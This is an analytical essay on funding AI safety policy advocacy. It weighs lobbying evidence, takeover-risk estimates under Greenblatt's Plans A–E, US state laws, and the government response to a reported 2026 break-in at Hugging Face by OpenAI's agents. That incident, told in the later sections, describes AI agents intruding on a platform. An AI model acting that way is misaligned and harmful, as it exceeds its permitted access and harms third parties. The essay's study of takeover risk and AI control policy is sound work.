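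Advocates are part of the reason. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA refused to sign it and sent its own submission. A funder who pays for meetings should therefore ask what the advocates say in them.

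Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, gives a similar diagnosis. He devised the Direct Institutional Plan, under which the campaign group ControlAI tells legislators openly about extinction risk. He thinks most policymakers have never heard of the problem, while most policy groups act as if policymakers know about it and need persuading, and so worry too much about looking respectable. However, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, reported from the AI summit in Delhi that officials in global policy circles had heard of AGI and dismissed it, partly because they took it for an American idea.

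If Alfour is right, a funder should spend its next dollar on more briefings. But officials would discount another briefing from the same people if Ball is right, and the funder should then look for messengers they trust, such as scientists from their own countries. It may be that Alfour is right about some places and Ball about others.

Some policy work can succeed even if officials aren't worried about AI risk. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends proposals that reduce AI risk and also serve goals officials already have. A government that cares about growth and innovation might fund AI tools for developing vaccines, which would also help against an engineered pathogen. Advocates must be honest about this, so the proposal has to actually serve the officials' goals. The approach suits vaccines and computer security better than an agreement to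 slow AI down, which has large downsides and which no government would sign for reasons other than AI risk.

### What political will could buy

The value of the whole chain depends on how much safer a determined government could make the world. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the most widely used estimate. It describes five plans, each needing less political will than the one before and leaving less time for safety work.

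| Plan | Who acts | Time or effort for safety | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years of slow, controlled development | 7%, later revised to 19% |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead over rivals | 1–3 years | Between A and D |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its lead on safety | 2–9 months | Between A and D |
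| D | A small team inside a company | A little computing power and no real delay | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | 75% |

Today's world is close to Plan D, in which perhaps ten people inside each company try to implement safety measures. On the original figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut takeover risk by 38 percentage points. Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about the agreement. His 2026 figures still put the risk at 45% under Plan D but put it at 19% under Plan A, a reduction of 26 points. Only a near-ideal version of Plan A would now cut risk by the original 38 points.

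He published the new figures with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a version of Plan A in detail. In it, the US and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can inspect. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

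Alexander also explains how the agreement could fail. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years after it took effect. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades, until Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips might be able to build a dangerous AI system after a little over ten years, and better algorithms would make cheating easier over time. Researchers therefore have to solve the safety problem within a decade or two of the agreement, so they must be ready to use that time.

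Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15%, close to Greenblatt's 19%. Their agreement is weak additional evidence because the two men work together, and no one can measure takeover risk under a treaty that does not exist.

Other people reject Plan A's premises. In Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If he is right, a treaty to delay it would have large downsides and prevent very little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts Plan A because he thinks humans working on alignment with AI's help would probably settle on wrong answers. He hopes that an attempt at Plan A would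 convince leaders to shut development down completely.

In 2025, Greenblatt advised concentrating on Plans C and D, because staff and leaders at AI companies could act on them without waiting for governments. CeSIA's head objects that this treats political will as fixed, when advocates could increase it. The objection is fair, but it needs evidence that advocates can increase political will substantially at a price donors can afford.

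### Evidence from other lobbying

Researchers have studied lobbying on other subjects for decades. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues randomly chose 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington around 2000, interviewed people on every side, and followed the issues for four years. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Having more money than the other side made little difference to who won. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot.

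They explain the failures by pointing out that existing policy already reflects earlier fights between the same groups. A new campaign seldom upsets that balance, because its opponents respond. This explanation fits federal AI legislation well, since companies there are defending a situation with few binding rules. It fits a treaty with China less well, because such a treaty has little in common with an ordinary domestic dispute. AI is also newer than most of the issues in the sample, so fewer politicians have settled positions, which may make persuasion easier. Because policy changes are rare but large, a funder would usually see no result from an advocacy grant after two years, whether the grant was good or bad.

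Lobbying can be worth the money even when it barely changes a policy's chance of passing. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) examined all energy legislation in the US Congress of 2007–2008 and the energy industry's lobbying. Kang estimated that lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy passed, but that the average return was still above 130% because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

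AI safety donors also reason that a small change in probability is worth paying for when the stakes are enormous. But Kang inferred the effect from a model of how companies decide what to spend, not from an experiment, so the result depends on that model. An energy company also knows fairly well which provision will raise its profits, whereas advocates are less sure which AI rules would reduce takeover risk. The small size of the effect is the finding that applies best to AI safety, and it should make a funder suspicious of anyone who promises to raise the chance of a major law by several percentage points for a few million dollars.

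In an experiment for *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members had donated to campaigns, but the organisation mentioned this only to a randomly chosen group of offices. Senior policymakers in those offices were available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. An AI safety group whose supporters give to campaigns could probably expect a similar advantage, within the tax rules on political gifts. However, the experiment measured only who came to the meeting and didn't track how anyone voted afterwards.

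Persuading people once they are listening is harder. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on US election campaigns in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate was that campaign contact had no effect on whom people voted for. Longer conversations do somewhat better. In deep canvassing, a canvasser talks with a voter for about ten minutes, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. Broockman and Kalla found that this shifted attitudes towards immigrants by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, and that the change lasted at least four months. Conversations that offered only arguments had no effect.

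CeSIA's head concludes from the figure of 0.08 standard deviations that a single 30-minute meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing. He wants funders to stop using another group's coverage of an institution as a reason to reject applicants, since officials take a problem seriously when they hear about it repeatedly from independent people. If the effects added up, about 12 conversations would move someone by one standard deviation, but no one has shown that they do.

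The experiments on voters are an imperfect guide to officials, who could be easier or harder to persuade. Most Americans already have firm opinions on immigration, whereas an official who has never thought about humans losing control of AI is more open to persuasion. Reading briefing papers is also part of her job. But a legislator who changes her mind has to answer to her party and to local employers, while a voter can change hers in private. The experiments are better evidence for the value of repeated contact and personal relationships than for any particular estimate of a briefing's effect.

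### The record in Washington, London and Ottawa

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress openly for strong laws against catastrophic AI risk. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience, and closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. In an appeal to donors shortly before it closed, its director, Green-Lowe, listed 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 appearances in mainstream news. An average of about six full-time-equivalent staff did this work.

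That makes a little over 11 years of one person's work, or about 35 congressional meetings per person per year. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, including overheads, the whole effort would have cost about $2.3 million. That is about $5,700 per meeting, although the staff also wrote legislation, research papers and a newsletter. On the same assumption, the funder's $10 million would pay for 50 years of one person's work, a little more than four times the Center for AI Policy's total.

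The results were more modest. Three senior congressional offices accepted the group's edits to bills they were drafting, such as edits to give a safety office more powers or protect its budget. None of those bills passed, though that Congress passed very few bills of any kind. Green-Lowe also wrote a complete model bill. It would require private auditors to examine the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a release if it found the audit inadequate. No member of Congress had introduced it by the time of the appeal.

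The group was also the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a fairly uncontroversial bill that would have spent only $5 million on ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. Green-Lowe was astonished that nobody else had endorsed it. For a funder, this is better evidence of the marginal value of advocacy than the number of meetings is. Dozens of people were researching biological risks from AI, but a bill on one of those risks had only one public supporter, so another advocate would have joined a field with almost nobody in it. The bill still did not pass.

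Green-Lowe thought the greatest benefit would come later. Legislative directors and committee lawyers had begun to ask his staff for advice, and he expected them to ask again after a warning event, a visible AI incident that might move Congress to act. The group lost most of the value of those relationships when it closed. It had contributed to its own troubles by hiring too quickly, putting some people in the wrong jobs and losing two founding members early, and other funders may have had good reasons to turn it down. A donor who wants to fund relationships has to be willing to support them for several years in which no law passes, and should care a great deal about who manages the organisation.

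ControlAI chose legislators who are easier to reach. It had briefed more than 70 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies by May 2025, and by December more than 100 had publicly supported binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. In Canada, a single employee, Samuel Buteau, assembled a group of MPs from several parties who signed ControlAI's statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. Under the same assumption about staff costs, the campaign cost perhaps $200,000 if he spent a year on it.

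*Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* cites a 33% conversion rate that appears to describe ControlAI's early briefings in Britain. The rate surprised AI safety people because the campaign had no existing network in politics. These results are evidence against the idea that politicians will laugh at anyone who mentions extinction, and good evidence for Alfour's view that many had never heard the argument.

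These results are weaker evidence that briefing politicians leads to laws. An MP outside the government risks very little by signing, and ministers decide which bills get time in Parliament. Politicians who agree to a briefing are also more open to the subject than those who refuse one, so the share who sign would probably fall as a campaign reached the rest. Few of the leading AI companies are based in Britain or Canada, so laws there would affect AI development less directly, though the two countries' support may still matter in treaty negotiations.

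### The state laws and the money against them

US states have gone further than Congress. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophic harm from their largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after strong industry opposition. The next year Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. Three advocacy groups, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, which in California means they helped write and promote it. Anthropic also supported it.

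In New York, the Secure AI Project worked closely with Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes on the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The final law lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

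These are the clearest cases in which AI safety advocates got a law passed, though they made concessions along the way. Both laws mainly require companies to disclose what they do, and a $1 million fine is tiny for a company with billions in revenue. On Greenblatt's scale, the laws improve Plan D a little but don't move the world out of it. Their sponsors can't claim all the credit, because they had allies, including one of the companies the laws would regulate. Even so, a few small organisations achieved more in two state capitals than a similar effort had in Congress. State laws are less secure, however, because Congress can override them.

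Passing a law doesn't guarantee that anyone will enforce it. CeSIA's head fears that the European Union's AI Act could lead to no meaningful penalties even where companies plainly break it, and he points to how rarely the EU has taken strong action under its law on social media platforms. A determined regulator could demand better risk management without any new research. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage AI risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic, but a company that adopted the best existing practice from each of its competitors would score 59%. Reaching that standard may reduce takeover risk by less than the percentages suggest, because the score is based on a checklist.

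Companies spend heavily to influence the same officials. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. It also counted 890 people lobbying on the EU's digital laws in 2025, more than there are members of the European Parliament.

In the United States, much of the new money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation in the November 2026 midterms. It named Bores as its first target, which could deter politicians elsewhere from sponsoring laws like New York's. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action,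 a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

Industry lobbying doesn't always succeed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although large technology companies had lobbied for one. The richer side also often lost in the sample that Baumgartner and colleagues studied. The amounts matter most to the funder when she chooses between elections and briefings. Her $10 million would be less than a tenth of what Leading the Future raised in one year. The same sum would pay for 50 person-years of advocacy in a field where McAleese counted 79 advocates worldwide. The head of CeSIA thinks perhaps five people in all of France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks.

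### An estimate for $10 million

Suppose that $10 million of advocacy raises the chance of moving from Plan D to Plan A by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. On Greenblatt's original figures, the move lowers takeover risk by 38 percentage points, so the advocacy lowers it by 0.038 points. On his revised figures, the move lowers the risk by 26 points, so the advocacy lowers it by 0.026. The 0.1 is a guess, so the table repeats the calculation for increases ten times smaller and ten times larger.

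| Increase in the chance of Plan A | Risk cut, original figures | Risk cut, revised figures | Cost of cutting risk by one point, revised figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.0038 points | 0.0026 points | $3.8 billion |
| 0.1 points | 0.038 points | 0.026 points | $385 million |
| 1 point | 0.38 points | 0.26 points | $38 million |

Greenblatt's revision changes the estimate by less than a third, while the guess about what advocates can achieve changes it a hundredfold. A funder who wants a better estimate should therefore research advocacy rather than refine the risk figures.

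Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the total chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%. If $10 million could add one percentage point, $100 million would add ten, as much as they expect all the world's politics to produce. That effect seems too large for ordinary advocacy, given the very small effects Kang found and the money opponents spend. It might be possible for a short time after a warning event, when officials are looking for proposals and few groups have any ready. In normal times, 0.01 to 0.1 points per $10 million is more plausible. The effect could be even smaller, since no advocate has yet brought any government close to such an agreement.

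The table also overstates the value of advocacy by crediting it with the whole gap between Plan D and Plan A. The world might have moved out of Plan D even without the grant. Governments are most likely to sign an agreement if the danger becomes obvious, and in that case companies would probably have become more careful anyway. The agreement might also collapse, as the one with Iran did.

Advocacy can also backfire. Ball worries that governments that act early will lock in bad rules. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can lead people to race or to found new AI companies, as happened with OpenAI. Others fear that campaigns will make AI safety a partisan cause. CeSIA's head replies that AI policy is already partisan and that advocates now have specific requests. This reply addresses Ngo's argument better than Ball's, which is strongest if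 takeover risk is low.

Three rough corrections reduce the grant's estimated benefit to about a fifth of the first estimate. First, suppose that in half of cases the world would have found a middle course with 30% risk without the grant. The average risk without an agreement is then 37.5%, which is 18.5 points above Greenblatt's 19%. Second, suppose that half of all agreements collapse and achieve nothing, beyond any failures the 19% already allows for. That leaves 9.25 points. Third, suppose the grant has a one in ten chance of backfiring and lowering the chance of an agreement by as much as it would otherwise have raised it. The expected increase in that chance then falls from 0.1 to 0.08 points, and the grant cuts takeover risk by 0.0074 points, at a cost of $1.35 billion per point. All three corrections are guesses, but each addresses something the simple calculation leaves out.

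Plan A's low risk also depends on ten years of safety research. An agreement would postpone the danger but solve little if no researchers were working on safety, and they might run out of time without the agreement. If the funder credits advocacy with the full 26-point reduction and technical research with the same reduction, she has counted it twice.

The calculation counts only the treaty, so it leaves out other possible gains. Greenblatt thinks that partial or badly executed versions of Plan A would still help, especially if they included verification and openness about research. On his original figures, moving from Plan E to Plan D is worth 30 points, nearly as much as the treaty, and requires only that companies let a small team do some serious safety work. If a strong disclosure law cut risk in Plan D by half a point, and $10 million raised its chance of passing by two points, the grant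 would cut risk by 0.01 points, slightly more than the corrected estimate for the treaty. Advocates have already gotten weaker laws of this kind passed twice.

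## When to approach governments, and which ones

If advocacy achieves most just after a warning event, the funder has to decide what to pay for until one happens. Some advocates would lobby for binding rules now. Others would spend the time before a crisis getting to know officials and drafting laws for them to take up afterward. A more cautious group would wait for better evidence about which rules work. Some people also assume that a bad enough incident will persuade governments without advocacy, which would make most of this work unnecessary.

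### Policy windows

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, is the best-known account of how crises change policy. Kingdon interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Officials worry about some problems and ignore others, specialists work on their favourite proposals for years, and elections change who is in charge. A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics shift. Someone with a proposal then has a short time to present it as the answer and find a politician to sponsor it.

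The USA PATRIOT Act shows how fast this can happen. President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Justice Department had wanted several of its powers for years. The attacks also ended other campaigns' chances. Congress had been seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights that summer but dropped it when attention moved to national security.

Policy windows close when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when a first attempt fails or when the news moves on. Some open on known dates. A new Congress meets in January 2027, a new president takes office in January 2029, and every year Congress passes a defence bill to which members attach other measures. A funder can prepare for these without guessing when an AI incident will occur. Kingdon's theory is less useful for windows that open unexpectedly, since people usually recognise a window only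 after a law has passed.

### How long governments take

| Process | Example | Time taken | Finish if begun in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New government unit without a new law | Britain's AI Safety Institute, from the announcement of its predecessor to its launch in 2023 | 6 months | Mid-2027 |
| State law | California, from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53 | 20 months | September 2028 |
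| Fast treaty | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, from formal talks to entry into force in 1989 | 25 months | Early 2029 |
| Major law | EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force in 2024 | 40 months | Spring 2030 |
| Arms treaty | START I, from first talks to entry into force in 1994 | 12.5 years | Mid-2039 |

Countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol quickly, partly because they had already agreed on a framework convention. An AI treaty between the United States and China would probably take longer to negotiate, as START did, unless both governments were badly frightened.

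If AI systems take over AI research by the end of 2027, new statutes will come too late, and only new government units and existing government powers will matter. If this happens in 2035 instead, governments will have time to pass a major law, revise it once and conclude a fast treaty. If it happens in 2045, they will have time even for a treaty as slow as START.

The weights for planning allow a rough estimate of how much value is lost by waiting. Suppose a major law takes 40 months. If advocates start in January 2027, the law takes effect in spring 2030 and covers about 48% of the weight under the standard multipliers. If they wait two years for better evidence, it takes effect in spring 2032 and covers 36%. The later law would have to be a third better to make up for the delay, or about a fifth better with equal multipliers. Two years of research might well improve a detailed rule, such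 as one about what auditors must test, by that much, but it is less likely to improve a simple rule that protects whistleblowers.

Neither law would help before 2029, the period with 44% of the weight. Someone who expects automation by then should press officials to use the powers they already have and not spend much on a new statute.

### Lobbying now or building capacity first

Green-Lowe wants to move people from research into advocacy immediately. He thinks the main problem is that companies gain from releasing a model early while everyone else bears most of the risk, and that more research won't change this incentive. He favours requiring developers to get a second opinion, for example from an auditor, insurer or regulator, before they release a billion-dollar model. He estimates that a strict version would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion.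 If the rules had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, their expected benefit would be $1 trillion, at $1 million per life.

The 0.1% is a guess, and similar arithmetic would justify almost any work on catastrophic risk, including the technical research that competes for the same money. The arithmetic is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show which option is better.

His reasons for not waiting are better. People learn advocacy by doing it, so a movement that spends three years writing papers will be little better at politics afterwards. Experienced lobbyists often have families and mortgages, so they want a longer commitment than a one-year grant. Delay would not avoid opposition either, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and a bill moves too slowly through Congress to escape their notice. AI is also changing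 faster each year, so regulators are unlikely to find the subject easier in 2029.

Green-Lowe is confident that the best available policies would help. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, assume that nobody yet knows the best way to govern transformative AI. They still want governments to start early, because agencies take a long time to acquire expertise and authority. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, secure channels between allied governments, tests of models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They say this would cost taxpayers some money, burden companies very little, and let governments leave heavier regulation until the need for it was clear.

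Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make a similar case but are much more pessimistic about the risk. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think the world will eventually have to halt frontier AI development. They propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and want it ready before governments have the will to use it. Winter and Bullock expect AI's benefits to outweigh its risks. Support for building capacity therefore doesn't depend on pessimism, although the two pairs would build different things, since a reporting office can tell a government what companies are doing but can't find hidden chips in another country.

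Government capacity, such as a testing office or an incident-reporting rule, is probably the best thing for most advocates to ask for now. Such measures are easier to pass than a ban, still make sense if AI arrives late, and give officials something to act on after a crisis. But capacity is worth little if nobody uses it, and a hostile administration can cut off a new office's funding. Advocates can lobby for capacity while they draft stronger laws, so the funder does not have to choose between lobbying and preparing.

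### What governments did after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack is a reasonable test of whether a crisis can substitute for advocacy, particularly because Congress already had a proposal. In early June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month. It would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

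By September, lawmakers were alarmed. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reported separate demands for information, and *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) described 16 questions from Josh Hawley, with answers due by 1 October. Senators were also negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But binding safeguards stalled, and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

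| Date | Response | Binding effect on AI developers by early December |
|---|---|---|
| September | Senators' questions to OpenAI | None |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | None |
| 4 October | "Super Intelligence Force", with a report due in 120 days | None |
| October | Federal Trade Commission subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | They must hand over documents |
| 16 November | Commerce Department rule on renting restricted chips abroad | Limits Chinese developers' access to chips |
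| 19 November | Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI | None |
| Pending | FRONTIER Act and other bills | None unless they pass |

In the one-page White House accord, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, and admit outside auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A committee of each company's board would review the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". In December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies had since promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and to hold the first oversight committee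 meeting by 31 January 2027. If they keep these promises, the accord may still reduce risk. It could also persuade officials that they have dealt with the problem, which is one of the reasons Kingdon gives for a policy window closing.

The subpoenas legally require the companies to produce documents about recent security incidents, but not to change their models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the inquiry as an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. Florida went further and sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, though such an order would bind only that company.

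Talks with China also moved ahead. In late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover methods for testing models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer, with Xi calling for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets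 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). None of this limits how either country trains its models, so it is still very far from Plan A.

The government acted fastest in response to a spy scandal. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive to be a Chinese asset. Eighteen days later the Commerce Department issued a binding rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened to retaliate. Officials already knew about the loophole, and the department needed no new law to act on it. The hearings that Congress scheduled for early December were also about Nvidia. Alarm about AI can therefore produce quick rules that have little to do with takeover risk.

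The July attack had some political effect. The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though some were probably thinking about electricity bills, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors and to preserve stricter state laws. More than two dozen House members have also formed a caucus that plans to investigate future AI incidents and advise Congress on its response.

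Five months after the attack, no new federal law required developers to make their models safer. This is good evidence against the idea that a crisis can replace advocacy, though a larger disaster might have had a larger effect. The aftermath only partly supports the case for preparation, because the FRONTIER Act was ready and still did not pass. But lawmakers are now strengthening a bill that predates the attack, as Kingdon's theory predicts.

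These events don't show how much advocates contributed. An Anthropic researcher's resignation, Anthropic's own call for a slowdown and the election all came within a few months of the attack. The Federal Trade Commission had begun its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios. Advocates may have shaped the wording of several bills, or politicians may have reached the same ideas by reading the news. A researcher could learn more by comparing the bills with advocates' earlier drafts and interviewing the staff who wrote the bills.

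The funder can still use the episode to revise her estimate. If $10 million adds one percentage point to the chance of Plan A during a window but only 0.1 points in normal times, preparing for a window is better whenever the chance of a usable one is above 10%. The July attack led to an incident channel rather than joint control of chips, so one point now looks too high. At 0.3 points, the chance of a window would have to exceed 33%. A funder who started only after the attack and needed six months to choose a group and hire staff would have missed the accord and the election, although her team would have been ready for the new Congress.

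### How early advocacy can backfire

Dean Ball's worry about locking in bad rules has some support in the history of rushed laws. Congress gave 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006, so an expiry date is a weaker protection than it seems. The FRONTIER Act raises a related problem that should trouble safety advocates more than it troubles Ball. Its original text would stop states from imposing their own duties on audits and incident reporting. If Congress hurried through a weak federal law, it could override stronger state laws and then lose interest.

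Green-Lowe replies that an imperfect law still protects people until it becomes obsolete, and that his model bill would create an office whose only job was to keep the technical thresholds up to date. The FRONTIER Act would impose duties on developers above 10²⁶ training operations, whereas a rival bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause the development of systems trained with a tenth as many, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Nobody knows which number will make sense in 2030, so thresholds do need updating. His reply is convincing for reporting and audits, which a later Congress can easily change. It is less convincing for a licensing system, because companies that already hold licences may lobby to keep it.

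Richard Ngo fears that officials who learn how powerful AI could become will want to race. The Trump administration now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the president created his new task force to keep America in the lead. Bessent also thinks that American laboratories have to stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Officials can accept the idea of superintelligence without accepting the case for caution, although there is no sign that safety advocates caused this.

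Green-Lowe answers that the secret is already out, since famous talk-show hosts and the Pope discuss AI. That is true in Washington, but it also makes raising general awareness less useful there, because officials who already know about the issue need a specific request. Both the benefit and the danger of telling leaders about superintelligence are larger in a country where they have not yet thought about it.

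An AI safety campaign that Republicans see as Democratic will get almost nothing passed for two years. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but President Trump, who has called AI safety warnings a "hoax", can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so safety advocates would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes.

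The parties have not divided neatly over AI safety so far. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the Trump administration opposed a safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. The bill had no opposition in a House committee but died in the state senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons. Green-Lowe thinks roughly four hours of training per person is enough to stop advocates from sounding partisan, and he recommends hiring from both parties and backing bills with sponsors from both. Training can't stop politicians from making AI an election issue, but a funder can reduce that risk by paying for groups that Republicans already trust.

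Advocates also risk losing credibility if AI arrives late, as Ord warned. They can avoid most of this risk by giving a range of dates and asking for measures that would be sensible at any of them. Staying silent is also risky, because if a disaster followed, the public would want to know why experts had said nothing.

### Choosing a country

The United States is the most important target if advanced AI arrives soon, because it has jurisdiction over the leading companies and most of their chips. Until 2029, advocates will have to work mainly with the Trump administration, which can act quickly under existing law but has ruled out mandatory licences for new models. Delaney's advice to plan for a later administration makes sense for a comprehensive law, but not for anyone who expects AI research to be fully automated in 2027. State governments are a useful second choice, partly because advocates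 can build relationships with state legislators who later move to Washington. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills, will enter Congress in January.

China matters more the longer timelines are, because it may be leading AI development by then, as MacAskill and Taylor suggest. It also has to sign any version of Plan A, however short timelines are. Although Western funders can't lobby in Beijing as they would in Washington, they can pay for meetings between Chinese and Western scientists and for research on how each side could check the other's data centres. This work takes years, so it has to begin long before the treaty it supports.

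The European Union already has a binding AI law, so advocates there can work on enforcement. Many hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which companies change their products everywhere to keep access to the European market. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that this is no longer realistic. He considers the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice effective on paper, but he expects American companies to ask their government for help whenever a rule becomes a real burden. He also doubts that the EU achieved much more than California did with SB 53.

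Leicht extends the criticism to all middle powers, the countries outside the United States and China that have some influence over AI. He argues that when safety groups in these countries ask governments to use their limited influence on a global cause, the groups lose trust at home and make AI safety look like foreign interference to Americans. He thinks they should prepare their countries for AI-assisted crime and terrorism, protect workers' incomes, and prevent conflicts that would make the arrival of superintelligence more dangerous.

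The events of autumn 2026 partly support Leicht, since the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI without any middle power present. The best reply is that some middle powers control things the countries leading in AI need. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan supply essential equipment for making them. Forethought proposes that such countries bargain for continued access to the best AI models and, if the United States seems on course to dominate everyone, demand a slowdown. They would threaten to sell chips and equipment to China instead. The proposal is not a response to Leicht, and Forethought lists serious risks. Alarmed governments could join the race and bring the dangerous period closer, and more strong powers could mean more wars.

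Leicht agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have leverage, though he thinks using it would be economic suicide. He is probably right about a threat by one country acting alone. But under Plan A, the United States and China would need help from the countries that make the chips to control the supply of new ones. The chip-producing countries would be joining an agreement that both great powers wanted, so officials who already understood how to track chips would be useful even if they could never have forced the agreement. Both sides of the argument also recommend appealing to the national interest when approaching ministers.

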